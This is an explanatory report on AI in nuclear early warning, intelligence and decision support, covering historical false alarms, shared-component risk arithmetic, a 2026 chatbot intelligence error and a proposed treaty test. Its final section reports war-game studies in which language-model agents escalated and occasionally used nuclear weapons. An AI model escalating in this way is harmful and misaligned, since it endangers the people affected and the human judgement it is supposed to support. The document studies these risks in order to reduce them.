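No warning crew has ever had a real nuclear attack to learn from. States guard against error by comparing separate sources of evidence before anyone tells a president that missiles are coming. AI could make each source more reliable, but it could also cause several sources to lose their independence without anyone intending it.

### The warning chain

The infrared satellites that begin the chain can detect a long-range missile's exhaust only during the first few minutes of flight, while its engines burn. The United States began launching Defense Support Program satellites for this purpose in 1970. The Space Force retired the last two in September 2026 as it prepared to field a new generation (Albon, *Space Force Sunsets Last 1970s-Era Missile Warning Satellites*, 2026).

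A satellite detection sets off an alert at the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian command. *Assessing and Managing the Benefits and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (Hruby and Miller 2021), a paper for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes the next steps. Analysts check whether the detection is genuine, whether ground-based radar corroborates it, and whether the calculated path and target are right. The radars are semi-automated. Software distinguishes types of object and calculates launch and impact points, and trained operators make the final check. If the analysts believe the threat is real, they inform military and political leaders; otherwise, the notification goes no further. In an attack by land-based missiles, the leaders have about 15 minutes to decide how to respond.

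Most detections lead only to a brief conference call. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (Podvig, 2023) reconstructs the procedures of that period from declassified records. In 1979 and 1980, the main US command centres held between 1,500 and 2,000 routine calls a year about missile events, and judged fewer than 100 of those events a possible threat to North America. A more serious event led to a second type of call, which included senior officers, and the highest type included the president. Nobody had convened the highest type before 1980, and probably nobody has since.

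Russia arranges the human check differently. According to Hruby and Miller, its system sends leaders an automated warning when it records a launch. A duty operator reports through a separate channel and can argue for blocking the warning if he suspects an error, so a leader might see the warning before the objection. Hruby and Miller wrote in 2021 that China relied entirely on ground-based sensors, though Russia was helping it build a system that probably included satellites.

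The American warning chain depends on confirmation by two physically different kinds of sensor, a practice specialists call dual phenomenology. Infrared satellites detect heat, while radars detect their own radio waves reflected from an object. Sunlight reflected off a cloud might resemble rocket exhaust in satellite data but produces no radar echo, and space debris produces an echo but no exhaust. A detection by one satellite is enough for NORAD's analysts to start work, but the formal alert to command centres requires both kinds of evidence.

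This confirmation takes time because a radar cannot detect a distant missile until it has climbed above the horizon. It takes longer for hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight and which today's ground radars detect later than ballistic missiles. Hruby and Miller suggest that a future system might have to rely on two different kinds of space sensor instead.

### Where AI could enter

A model at the sensor could separate missiles from noise. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026), an article for the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, cites machine-learning software that Northrop Grumman was developing for the Space Force in 2024. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether the object is likely to be a missile.

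A classifier could then compare the heat signature with those of earlier launches to check that the launch is credible and identify the missile. For hypersonic weapons, Hruby and Miller imagine a model that uses the weapon's path so far to predict likely targets. The predictions improve with more tracking data, but waiting for that data leaves less time for a decision.

The next step is fusion, in which a model combines data from several sensors into one picture and may attach a confidence score. NORAD was reportedly working on such a system, called Pathfinder, in 2021. In September 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that brings in commercial technology, asked companies for a more ambitious one. Military Times' *Pentagon looks to AI to identify space and missile threats* (2026) describes software that would combine radar, satellite imagery, live video and classified intelligence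 reports. It would have to display results within five seconds of receiving the data, and preferably within two. It would send "confidence-scored alerts" to analysts who make the decision, to people who only supervise, or to automated workflows. The article discusses the project as missile defence rather than nuclear command, but a nuclear warning centre does much the same job.

A language model could also write the alert. "Possible launch, one sensor" and "Launch detected, confirmation pending" could describe the same data, but a leader with only minutes to decide might respond to them differently.

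Some commanders have wanted to automate more of missile detection. In February 2020 General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of US Northern Command, told Congress that people should supervise the process rather than approve each step, because machines are faster.

### The false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983

On 9 November 1979 NORAD's computers showed a full-scale Soviet attack. Missile crews went to their highest alert, bomber crews boarded their aircraft, and the president's airborne command post took off without him. A technician had mistakenly loaded a training tape that simulated an attack, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*. The computer then sent the simulation to the main US warning centres. *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?* (Wright, 2016) calls this inexplicable.

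Somebody had designed the picture to be convincing, so studying the display would not have exposed the error. Radar and satellite data exposed it because neither showed an attack, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* recounts. Leaders decided against retaliation after six minutes, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists. Staff were also sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm, and they might have been less sceptical during a crisis.

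The June 1980 fault was in the communications equipment. At about 2.25 a.m. Washington time on 3 June, a display at Strategic Air Command in Nebraska, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles, showed two missiles launched from submarines. Eighteen seconds later it showed 200. Within about two minutes the duty controller had ordered bomber crews to start their engines. NORAD reported that no sensor had detected anything, and the display cleared but then showed 2,020 land-based missiles. A display at the Pentagon showed 200 missiles, and one later showed 220 that had "already impacted".

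Podvig finds the human response hard to explain. According to a Senate report, every command post was convinced that the data were wrong. Yet the Pentagon's duty officer raised the conference call to the second level, and a command aircraft took off in the Pacific. The alert lasted 33 minutes. On 6 June the fault returned, and Strategic Air Command again sent crews to their aircraft, although it knew about the problem. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum written that day, confirms that some crews started their engines.

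Investigators traced the fault to a 47-cent chip that inserted the digit 2 at random into messages from NORAD to the other centres. NORAD continuously sent a count of incoming missiles so that staff could check that the circuits worked, so the chip's errors appeared as incoming missiles. The satellites and radars were independent of each other, and both gave correct data. But the chip processed messages after NORAD had combined that data, so one fault could mislead three command centres.

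It helped the staff that some sensor data reached the other centres directly, without passing through NORAD, so duty officers could compare two sets of displays. It also helped that the false numbers disagreed. On 6 June the displays showed 2,000 missiles at one centre, 6 at another and 2,020 at a third. An AI model that misread an event might send every centre the same plausible picture. Podvig adds that operators gave the faulty display a lot of weight even though they had direct sensor data. He doubts that a call to NORAD would settle whether the warning was real if the display came from an AI system that NORAD did not understand.

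In September 1983 the Soviet satellite system Oko reported five American missiles. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, doubted the report because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles and because the system was new. According to *What happens if AI goes nuclear?* (Messmer 2025), he did not report an attack, and investigators later blamed sunlight on clouds. Podvig cautions that the real story is a bit more complicated. Even in the simple version, Petrov's best reason for doubt came from his own understanding of how a nuclear war might start rather than from the system. The small number of missiles also helped him, since a false report of 500 would have looked much more like a first strike.

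### The chance that an alarm is real

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a shared component is so dangerous. Suppose that the chance of an attack in any given hour is one in a million. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks, and in hours without an attack it raises a false alarm once in 10,000. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that an alarm is real:

P(attack | alarm) = P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) ÷ [P(alarm | attack) × P(attack) + P(alarm | no attack) × P(no attack)]

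Suppose there were 100 missile attacks in 100 million hours, and a sensor detected 99 of them but also raised about 10,000 false alarms. Only 99 of its 10,099 alarms, or about 1 per cent, would be real, because attacks this rare would be far outnumbered by the false alarms of even a very accurate sensor.

Now suppose that an alert requires two independent sensors to agree. Both would detect about 98 of the 100 attacks, but they would raise a false alarm in the same hour only about once (100 million × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000). About 98 of the 99 alerts, or 99 per cent, would be real.

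Finally, suppose that the same AI component processes the data from both sensors, and that it causes 1 per cent of each sensor's false alarms, each time affecting both sensors at once. That adds 100 false alerts to the one caused by coincidence, so 98 of 199 alerts are now real, or about 49 per cent.

| Arrangement | False alerts in 100 million hours | Average time between them | Chance that an alert is real |
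|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 10,000 | 14 months | 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 1 | 11,400 years | 99% |
| Two sensors, 1% of false alarms shared | 101 | 113 years | 49% |
| The same, but AI cuts each sensor's false alarms tenfold | 10 | 1,140 years | 91% |

In the last row, the two sensors with AI produce ten times as many false alerts as the older, independent pair did, even though each sensor raises only a tenth as many false alarms. An engineer who tested either sensor alone would report a great success. With 1 per cent of false alarms shared, the AI would have to cut each sensor's false alarms about a hundredfold to match the older pair.

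The answer also depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If the chance of an attack during a crisis is one in 1,000 per hour, an alarm from a single sensor would be real about 91 per cent of the time. A confidence score therefore means little unless the crew knows what chance of attack the model assumed. Agahi writes that a model may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context to judge whether a launch is a threat.

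The arithmetic shows why a treaty would have to assess warning tools together when they share components, even though real sensors are never perfectly independent and nobody outside the warning centres knows the true rates. Inspectors would have to ask which models, training data and software updates the tools share, and where their data streams are first combined.

Modern systems have many such meeting points. In April 2026 the American company Kratos won a $446.8 million agreement to link old and new ground equipment for missile-warning satellites into a single global network (Taylor 2026, *Ground system for missile warning satellites to be supplied*). The announcement concerns ground equipment, not AI, but a model installed in such a network could affect data from many satellites at once and would give an attacker a single target. Hruby and Miller warn that a third party might feed AI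 fake signals of a missile attack.

### Fewer false alarms or more

AI in early warning could give leaders more time, as Messmer argues, and help to catch equipment faults. Agahi suggests that a model could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings and alert operators when a warning comes from a broken part. Such a program might have detected in 1980 that three centres were showing different attacks, though a simple written rule could have done so too. Hruby and Miller conclude that AI used with today's satellites and radars would probably make nuclear war less likely if states manage the risks.

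The value of the extra time depends on how it is gained. If a computer calculates a trajectory in two seconds instead of sixty, leaders gain nearly a minute and lose nothing. But Hruby and Miller also describe a system that would warn leaders before radars had confirmed a launch, if satellites had already detected preparations at the site. Leaders could start to deliberate, then change course if the radars later detected nothing. This would gain several minutes, but leaders would be acting on warnings from one kind of sensor, and in the example above 99 out of 100 such warnings are false. Evidence of preparations would improve those odds, but perhaps not by much if the preparations were for an exercise.

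Nobody has enough data to determine how well an AI warning system would work. Test launches provide real heat signatures, and engineers can simulate the exhaust of missiles that their owners rarely test. There is much less data on hypersonic missiles, and almost none on failures of the warning system itself. NORAD estimated that its computers or communications equipment sent out false information two or three times a year, but it kept no record of these events before June 1980. Sources disagree even about when some famous incidents happened. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* dates the night-time call that told national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski of a Soviet attack to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to June 1980.

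Engineers can fill gaps in the training data with synthetic data, but Hruby and Miller consider this no substitute for large amounts of real data. A model trained on simulated attacks learns what its designers think an attack looks like. Messmer adds that peacetime data differ from crisis data, so a model might misread signals in a crisis.

Testing has the same problem. To be 95 per cent sure that a sensor raises a false alarm less than once in 10,000 hours, engineers would have to run it for about 30,000 hours, or nearly three and a half years, without a false alarm. Showing with the same confidence that a shared component misleads both sensors less than once in a million hours would take more than 340 years. Engineers could shorten the tests by replaying old recordings, but these would not include the new weather, weapon or software fault that caused the next false alarm.

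Officials worry about missed attacks as well as false alarms. Su and colleagues report that the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike may push states to use AI more widely and sooner. Every warning system has a threshold above which it reports a launch, and lowering it detects more real attacks but also produces more false alarms. If officials lowered the threshold on both sensors in the example so that each detected 99.9 per cent of attacks but raised ten times as many false alarms, only about half of the alerts would be real, even if the sensors shared no component. A government that relies on launch on warning has more reason than others to set a low threshold, and less time to discover that an alert is false.

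### Three warning tools under the four-question test

A noise filter on satellite data reaches a nuclear function, and its errors could change the outcome, either by reporting noise as a missile or by discarding a real one. The answers to the other two questions depend on how engineers install the filter, which is ancillary if people can check it in time and undo its effect. They can check it in time if it marks doubtful tracks instead of deleting them, if the crew can still see the original data, and if the radar data go through different software. They can undo its effect if nobody moves forces on the satellite report alone. A false track then leads to no action when the radars detect no missile, and a launch that the filter missed appears on radar some minutes later.

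Nobody can recover the minutes lost when a warning system misses a launch. For a state that relies on launch on warning, the filter would therefore pass question 4 only if the crew could spot the discarded track almost at once. If the filter also cleaned the radar data, it would fail question 3 and the treaty would prohibit it, even if the program looked modest.

A fusion model that gives a live warning crew a single confidence score is prohibited. Even a score of 0.97 does not independently confirm the warning, and in a fast attack the crew would have little time to check the separate satellite and radar feeds. If the score also triggers an automated workflow, there may be no crew to check it.

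A state might try to keep using the model by separating the satellite and radar displays and having the crew record its own judgement before it sees the score. This design is much safer because the model would act as a second opinion, and the crew would know when the model disagreed with its judgement. The use could qualify as ancillary if exercises showed that crews could finish their own assessment in the time allowed by the shortest attack they might face, and if commanders took no irreversible step because of the score. Both conditions would be difficult to meet for an attack from a submarine close to the coast.

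An offline tool that reviews past alarms is the easiest of the three to allow. It might find that one satellite produces false tracks every spring when the sun is low. Its findings affect the warning function only when engineers use them to change a threshold or retrain a filter, but that is enough to keep the answers to the first two questions at yes. However, the engineers have months to check a finding against the original recordings, and they can restore the old settings if a change makes things worse. The tool would be prohibited if it adjusted the live thresholds itself during a crisis.

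The same software may handle both stored and live data. ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit wants software that stores several years of data for later analysis and delivers live results within five seconds. A treaty could allow the later analysis in a nuclear warning centre and prohibit the live use, but only if the two ran on separate systems. That separation could still fail, as it did in 1979, when a training tape reached the live displays.

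## Intelligence and surveillance

Warning sensors detect a missile only after launch. Before then, leaders depend on intelligence to judge what an adversary's nuclear forces are doing. Militaries collect much of that intelligence for non-nuclear purposes. For example, an analyst counting trucks at an army base for a conventional war plan may notice that some carry nuclear missiles. Su and colleagues treat intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance as part of strategic warning, but the same satellites and analysts also serve conventional commanders.

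Image-recognition software marks vehicles and ships in satellite pictures, and signal-sorting software picks out the radar pulses and radio messages that an analyst should examine. Other software translates intercepted messages and foreign broadcasts. Language models condense dozens of reports into a page, and forecasting models estimate what an adversary intends to do. All of these AI tools can influence a president without being connected to a nuclear network, because people pass on the results in reports.

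### From a satellite image to a briefing

Suppose a satellite photographs a base where an adversary keeps nuclear missiles on mobile launchers, large trucks that crews can drive away and hide. A classifier labels three vehicles on a nearby road as launchers, each with a confidence score of 0.81.

1. An imagery analyst with hundreds of pictures to review glances at the three vehicles, agrees with the labels and reports that three launchers have left the base. The report leaves out the scores.
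2. A second analyst combines this report with a machine-translated radio message and writes that the adversary is "probably dispersing" its missiles. She cites the first report, so her readers don't learn that its central claim came from software.
3. A language model condenses forty reports for the morning briefing, and its summary omits the word "probably".
4. The leader reads that the adversary is dispersing its missiles. Three AI tools contributed to that sentence, and nothing on the page shows it.

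The missing scores matter because the labels may be wrong. If each label has an 81 per cent chance of being right and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all three are right is 0.81 × 0.81 × 0.81, or about 53 per cent, and the chance that all three are wrong is under 1 per cent. But errors on the same road in the same light are probably related. If they always occur together, the chance that all three "launchers" are something else, such as fuel tankers in a convoy, rises to 19 per cent.

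AI systems can also make a single claim look confirmed by repeating it. Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order* describes a hypothetical case that begins with a fictional missile strike in a military exercise. One AI assistant summarises the strike, a second turns the summary into a staff briefing, and a third retrieves the briefing and proposes an urgent response. The "exercise" label is lost in the process, and an officer sees three consistent documents that all derive from one invented event.

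### The Chinese cargo ship

In 2026 a chain of this kind nearly led to an armed boarding. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that a false report circulated across the US military that spring, during the war with Iran. According to the false report, a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

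An analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about a Chinese ship's manifest, according to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot’s false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst used AI again to turn the answer into an intelligence report. The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship* describes the report as "formatted like any other", and commanders treated it as accurate. Aircraft were in the air and boarding teams were preparing when officials read the report more closely, discovered AI's role and called off the operation.

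The story rests on four unnamed sources. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the underlying intelligence answered CNN's questions. Retellings differ on whether the analyst gave the chatbot secret intercepts or the chatbot retrieved them itself. CNN could not establish whether the tool was a commercial product or a government one. The difference may matter little, because a former senior official told CNN that the internal tools are mostly "copies of the commercial stuff wearing lipstick" (quoted in Hindustan Times, *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China*).

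Three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, have asked for inspectors general to investigate. Gulf News' *3 US Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* notes that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened.

If the sources are right, an AI error went through a formal report and set a military operation in motion before anyone traced it. There is no sign that it affected a nuclear alert or plan. People caught the error, though very late, and one source said similar errors had appeared elsewhere in the intelligence community. The public is more likely to hear of errors that somebody caught, so known cases are weak evidence of how often the checks fail.

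### Shanahan's argument about indirect influence

Shanahan described this type of risk in 2025, a year before the CNN story. He argued that even if militaries monitor AI carefully inside NC3, its use in neighbouring systems will indirectly influence nuclear decisions, and leaders may not know that AI is shaping their understanding of events. CNAS's *AI, Trust, and the Future of Warfare* (2026) identifies him as the founding director of Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. In his article, he lists Maven's image-recognition models among the applications that could amplify other inputs to a nuclear decision.

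He warns of cascading error, in which one model's flawed output becomes the next model's input and a small mistake has large consequences. Time pressure and automation bias make people less likely to stop the error. He thinks today's language models are too unreliable and opaque for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions, but expects their output to end up in that analysis anyway, sometimes without attribution. He therefore wants US leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment used to develop nuclear options.

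An adversary could also cause the errors deliberately. Shanahan mentions fabricated recordings of political leaders and disinformation meant to distort the signs analysts watch for. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* adds that militaries have a reason to mix secret intelligence with commercial and public data, because more data generally makes AI tools more effective. But outsiders can tamper with public data. A state that plants false shipping records to protect a smuggler might not expect them to reach an analyst studying nuclear forces.

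A year later, Shanahan (2026), in *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, gave the indirect risks even more weight. He said the worst dangers may come less from putting AI in charge of the weapons than from AI that alters the information around commanders, speeds up their decisions, influences what they believe and increasingly acts on people's behalf. He also said that advanced models worsen automation bias and create a risk of "epistemic capture", which he considers more insidious and potentially more dangerous. A treaty that used this term would have to define it.

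*AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement* (Brittain-Hale and Soldaat, 2026) uses a different term, "algorithmic monoculture", for the danger that when many people rely on the same models, a command loses the variety of thinking that would help somebody notice what the models miss. Inspectors could look for this danger more easily, because they could at least count how many offices use the same model.

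Shanahan offers no estimate of how often indirect influence would change a nuclear decision. He writes that no existing simulation can reproduce the full complexity of nuclear command in a real crisis, and that exercises and wargames are essential but not sufficient. He also accepts that some of the effects may differ little from those before AI, when human analysts dropped caveats too. The cargo-ship case supports his claim that an AI error can pass unnoticed into a trusted report. His further claim that such a report could change a nuclear judgement is plausible but has no confirmed example.

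### Project Maven and general-purpose models

The Pentagon set up Project Maven in 2017. The US military now uses the Maven Smart System for many tasks, including targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, according to Homeland Security News Wire. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites earlier reports that the Iran conflict was the first war in which the United States used AI to select targets at scale.

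It is unclear how far AI caused mistakes in that war. The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that investigators blamed a strike that killed an estimated 120 children at an Iranian school on a missed note from an intelligence analyst and systems that did not exchange data. The three senators cite public reports that an AI targeting platform relied on outdated geographical data for a strike in Minab, Iran.

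General-purpose models have spread even faster than specialised tools. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to give leading American models to the department's three million civilian and military personnel "at all classification levels". TechRadar's *It almost started a war* reports that more than 1.3 million of them used the department's GenAI.mil service within five months and entered tens of millions of prompts. Engadget's *AI almost led the US military to start a war with China* lists a reported deal in February for the military to use SpaceXAI's Grok and a partnership in May with Nvidia, Microsoft and Amazon. CNN's sources said there is no single set of rules for checking what these tools produce.

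None of this shows that anyone uses the models in nuclear work. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (War on the Rocks), Paul Scharre and Michael Depp say that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. They add that progress continues, for example in cybersecurity for NC3.

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* gives a much more alarming account. It uses government documents, contracts and commanders' statements to argue that the AI used in Iran is coming to the nuclear arsenal through "left of launch" systems, which predict a missile launch and identify what to disable to prevent it. Both accounts could be right, since the first describes current priorities and the second describes a future direction. But the article traces the term "left of launch" to a 2014 memo about missile defence,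 which is weak evidence about nuclear forces.

Hirsh (2025), in *The AI Doomsday Machine Is Closer to Reality Than You Think*, quotes Jon Wolfsthal of the Federation of American Scientists, who could find no standing Pentagon guidance on whether or how to integrate AI into NC3. Evidence about other countries is even thinner. Saalman (2026) had to rely largely on technical, media and industry reports for *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, which lists AI for situational awareness in Chinese radars and early-warning platforms, and an AI accelerator for imagery and reconnaissance on India's Rafale fighters.

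### Where to stop looking upstream

A treaty that banned every AI system that might influence a nuclear judgement would ban most military AI. Suppose that GenAI.mil users entered 30 million prompts in five months and that one in 10,000 contributed to a nuclear assessment. That would be 3,000 prompts, or about 20 a day. Nobody could identify them in advance, and no military would give up all the others to prevent them. Shanahan himself writes that the goal is not to halt AI adoption.

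This is a good objection to banning upstream systems, but not to examining them. The four-question test prohibits an upstream use only if people could not check its output in time or could not undo the effect, and most intelligence work leaves time for both. Officials still need to know how far back from a nuclear decision to look. The table compares three possible cut-off rules.

| Cut-off rule | What it would cover | Would it cover the cargo-ship chatbot? | Main weakness |
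|---|---|---|---|
| Direct feeds only | Software that sends its output straight into an NC3 system | No | People carry most intelligence to leaders in reports |
| Products cited in nuclear briefings | AI used to prepare any report that such a briefing cites | Only if a nuclear briefing cited the report | Staff can omit a citation, and a cited report can conceal AI used in its own sources |
| Any system able to change a nuclear briefing | Nearly all intelligence software, as well as office chatbots and search engines | Yes | Too many systems to declare or inspect |

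The direct-feed rule is the easiest to verify, since inspectors could trace cables and data links, but it would miss the whole chain in the satellite example. The broadest rule would include that chain but would cover so many systems that a government could not comply.

The citation rule could work if it covered everything the briefing relies on, cited or not, and required staff to trace each important claim back to the original picture, recording or document. The duty would then fall on the small office that prepares nuclear briefings rather than on millions of users. If that office could not trace a claim in time, it would have to leave the claim out or tell the leader that nobody had checked it. The process would be slow and would depend on earlier authors labelling their use of AI. The rule also would not cover what a leader hears in a phone call or sees on television.

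All three rules are a poor fit for the danger in the cargo-ship case, which was a clash at sea with a nuclear-armed country. Only the broadest would certainly have covered the chatbot, because it covers almost everything. The senators' letter suggests another trigger, which is whether a report might prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary". The senators want strong standards to keep AI errors out of all intelligence reports, particularly these. No standard can keep out every error, but the trigger is useful because officers know whose ship they are about to board. A treaty could require a check of the original evidence before any operation against a nuclear-armed country, even when no nuclear office is involved.

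### Tracking launchers and submarines

AI surveillance can affect nuclear stability even when it works correctly and isn't connected to a nuclear network. States put missiles on trucks and submarines to make them hard to find, so that enough should survive a first strike to retaliate. Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build more of them. Reliable tracking could create both incentives. A country that could locate all its rival's missiles might be tempted to strike first, and the rival might launch early for fear of losing them, or build more kinds of weapon.

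There is little public evidence on how well such tracking works. Measured detection rates against real launchers or submarines are hard to find, and a military that had good ones would probably keep them secret. In a study for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025) list new vulnerabilities of nuclear forces first among the risks of commercial innovation, but they also list more resilient deterrence among its opportunities. In ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, the former US officials Pranay Vaddi and Chris McGuire discuss AI that makes the oceans transparent as a future capability.

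To locate all of a country's mobile launchers, a rival would have to track each one almost perfectly. If the country has 100 launchers and the rival has a 90 per cent chance of locating each one, independently of the others, the chance of locating all 100 is 0.9 to the power of 100, or about 0.003 per cent. On average, ten launchers would escape. Even with a 99 per cent chance for each launcher, the chance of finding them all is only 37 per cent. Locations also go out of date quickly. Half an hour after being photographed, a truck that drives at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of up to about 1,260 square kilometres.

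Smaller submarine forces are more exposed. Britain may have only one missile submarine on patrol, so a rival that found it could threaten all the nuclear weapons Britain has at sea. Fear of detection can also change policy long before the technology works, because a submarine serves for decades and its owners must plan for the sensors it may face near the end of its life.

Some Chinese experts see a benefit in better surveillance. Saalman describes a 2018 report from Tsinghua University which argued that better reconnaissance could give leaders more credible information when nuclear-armed states distrust each other and struggle to guess each other's intentions. The report added that countries could offset the resulting threat to their forces, for example by strengthening their missile silos. The argument is reasonable but incomplete. An image showing launchers parked in their garages can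 reassure a government that expected an attack, but it also gives that government the coordinates it would need to strike the launchers.

The four-question test covers only errors, so limiting accurate tracking requires a separate agreement. That agreement might set aside sea areas where neither side hunts the other's submarines.

### Three intelligence tools under the four-question test

For an **image classifier** that searches satellite pictures for missile launchers, the answers to the first two questions are yes. When it flags a vehicle, an analyst can check the picture, but the pictures it does not flag are a harder problem. Suppose it sorts 10,000 pictures a day and passes 200 to analysts, who also examine a random 2 per cent of the rest. If a single rejected picture shows launchers leaving their base, the analysts have a 2 per cent chance of seeing it that day.

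The use could still be ancillary if people looked at every image of known missile bases, regardless of what the classifier found, and if commanders took no irreversible step until analysts had studied the original images. It would be prohibited if, in a crisis, analysts had time to look only at the images the software selected.

An **intent forecast** is harder to check because it concerns a decision that the adversary may not have made yet. Marine Insight's *Chinese AI system cuts simulated coastguard weapons use risk* describes a Chinese coastguard model that classifies foreign vessels as passing through, fishing or harassing. In simulations it identified the intention correctly 89.6 per cent of the time, against 68.5 per cent for the existing rule-based system, and the researchers think it could help commanders use less force. But someone had to specify each simulated vessel's intention,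 which gave the researchers correct answers to score against, and nobody has such answers for a foreign leader considering a nuclear strike.

The treaty should prohibit the use of AI forecasts of an adversary's intent in nuclear briefings during a crisis. Analysts can examine the troop movements behind a forecast, but they may not be able to tell in time whether the model has interpreted them correctly. The forecast's effect may also be impossible to undo. If it leads one state to raise its alert level and the adversary does the same, the adversary's response becomes new evidence for the model that an attack is coming. The same model would be ancillary in a yearly study of an adversary's doctrine, where analysts have months to challenge its conclusions.

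A **translation tool** is ancillary when it translates foreign military journals, because a linguist can check any important passage before anyone relies on it. Translating an intercepted order in a crisis is riskier, because confusing "practise leaving the base" with "leave the base" could make a drill look like a real dispersal. This use stays ancillary if a linguist listens to the original recording before the message affects an alert or an order, and if commanders can reverse whatever they do next. A second translation program trained on similar text would not be an adequate substitute for the linguist. Militaries want these tools most for languages in which they have too few linguists. If no linguist is available in time, the use is prohibited, and a state that wants to keep it would have to train more linguists.

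## Decision support for leaders and commanders

Militaries use the term "decision support" for almost any software that helps leaders work out how to respond to a possible attack, from a countdown clock to a program that recommends a strike. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) adopts a definition that covers both calculating figures and suggesting solutions for an expert to accept or reject. A treaty that put all these tools in one category could not ban programs that recommend strikes without also banning countdown clocks.

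### Six kinds of support

The table separates six tasks, with invented examples.

| Task | Example of an output | What people need in order to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying facts | "First impact in 14 minutes" | The sensor data behind the figure |
| Summarising reports | One page condensed from forty reports | The original reports and time to read them |
| Predicting a reaction | "The adversary will back down if we disperse our bombers" | Evidence of the adversary's intentions, which may not exist |
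| Generating options | A list of four possible responses | A list that other people drew up separately |
| Ranking options | The same four responses in order of merit | A separate ranking, and agreement on what counts as merit |
| Recommending one | "Choose option 2" | A separate judgement of the whole situation |

Tools lower in the table replace more of the leader's own reasoning. A leader who looks at a map still has to interpret it, think of responses and choose one, but a leader who receives a recommendation only has to accept or reject it. Errors can also build up, because a ranking depends on which options are listed, the list depends on a summary of events, and the summary may rest on intelligence that AI has already shaped. A tool near the top of the table can still be more dangerous than one near the bottom, since a display that falsely shows warheads landing could do more harm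 than a poor recommendation that a sceptical general argues against.

Leaving an option out can matter as much as recommending one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a leader sees four options, including "wait for radar confirmation", and chooses to wait 50 per cent of the time. If the software recommends waiting, he waits 70 per cent of the time. If it leaves waiting off the list, he thinks of it himself and does it only 15 per cent of the time. Influence I is the difference an output makes to the chance of an action, so the recommendation scores 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20 and the omission scores 0.50 − 0.15 = 0.35. The omission would also be harder to notice, because a bad recommendation is on the page for someone to question.

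Staff officers had this power over leaders long before AI, since planners write most nuclear options in advance. But several officers from different services usually work on a list of options, and one of them may point out that it leaves out waiting. When a single model produces the list in a few seconds, that discussion happens only if someone makes time for it.

### The case for decision aids

Leaders in a crisis may have too much information and too little time to find the part they need. If a leader has six minutes and his staff spend two of them establishing which forces are at sea, a tool that answers immediately saves a third of his time. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) gives a real example from missile warning. NORAD's Pathfinder software draws on more than 300 sensors, whose data were previously kept in separate systems,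 and lets operators assess threats faster.

Decision aids can also relieve overworked staff. According to Kahn and colleagues, a US Army corps used the Maven Smart System to identify targets with only twenty people, and performed about as well as a unit in the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than two thousand. However, a smaller staff also leaves far fewer people who could notice a mistake.

Some advocates argue that a machine would advise more calmly than a frightened human. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi et al., 2024) mentions this argument but says that less emotional decisions "may or may not be an advantage". Fear, for example, probably helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962.

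US Strategic Command, which runs American nuclear forces, wants to go beyond displays. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the US promised only new technology for information display and data analysis to support the president. The command's 2025 posture statement, which Mishra and Reiner quote, mentions opportunities to move "toward adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML is machine learning), while keeping a human in the loop. Mishra and Reiner expect future military systems to generate and compare several courses of action in seconds, which would put the software well down the table.

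### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have used war games to test how language models make such decisions. In the experiment by Rivera and colleagues, eight AI agents each ran a fictional country for 14 simulated days. Each simulation used one model for all eight agents, and the researchers tried five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Each day the agents chose among 27 actions, ranging from diplomatic visits to nuclear strikes, and another model described the consequences. Some simulations began with an invasion or a cyberattack, and others began with no conflict.

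All five models escalated in some form, often suddenly, and most did so even when the game began peacefully. Arms races were common, and in rare cases an agent used nuclear weapons. The researchers reported GPT-4-Base's results separately because it had not received the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. All five models are now several generations old. The study matters mainly because it set the pattern for later studies.

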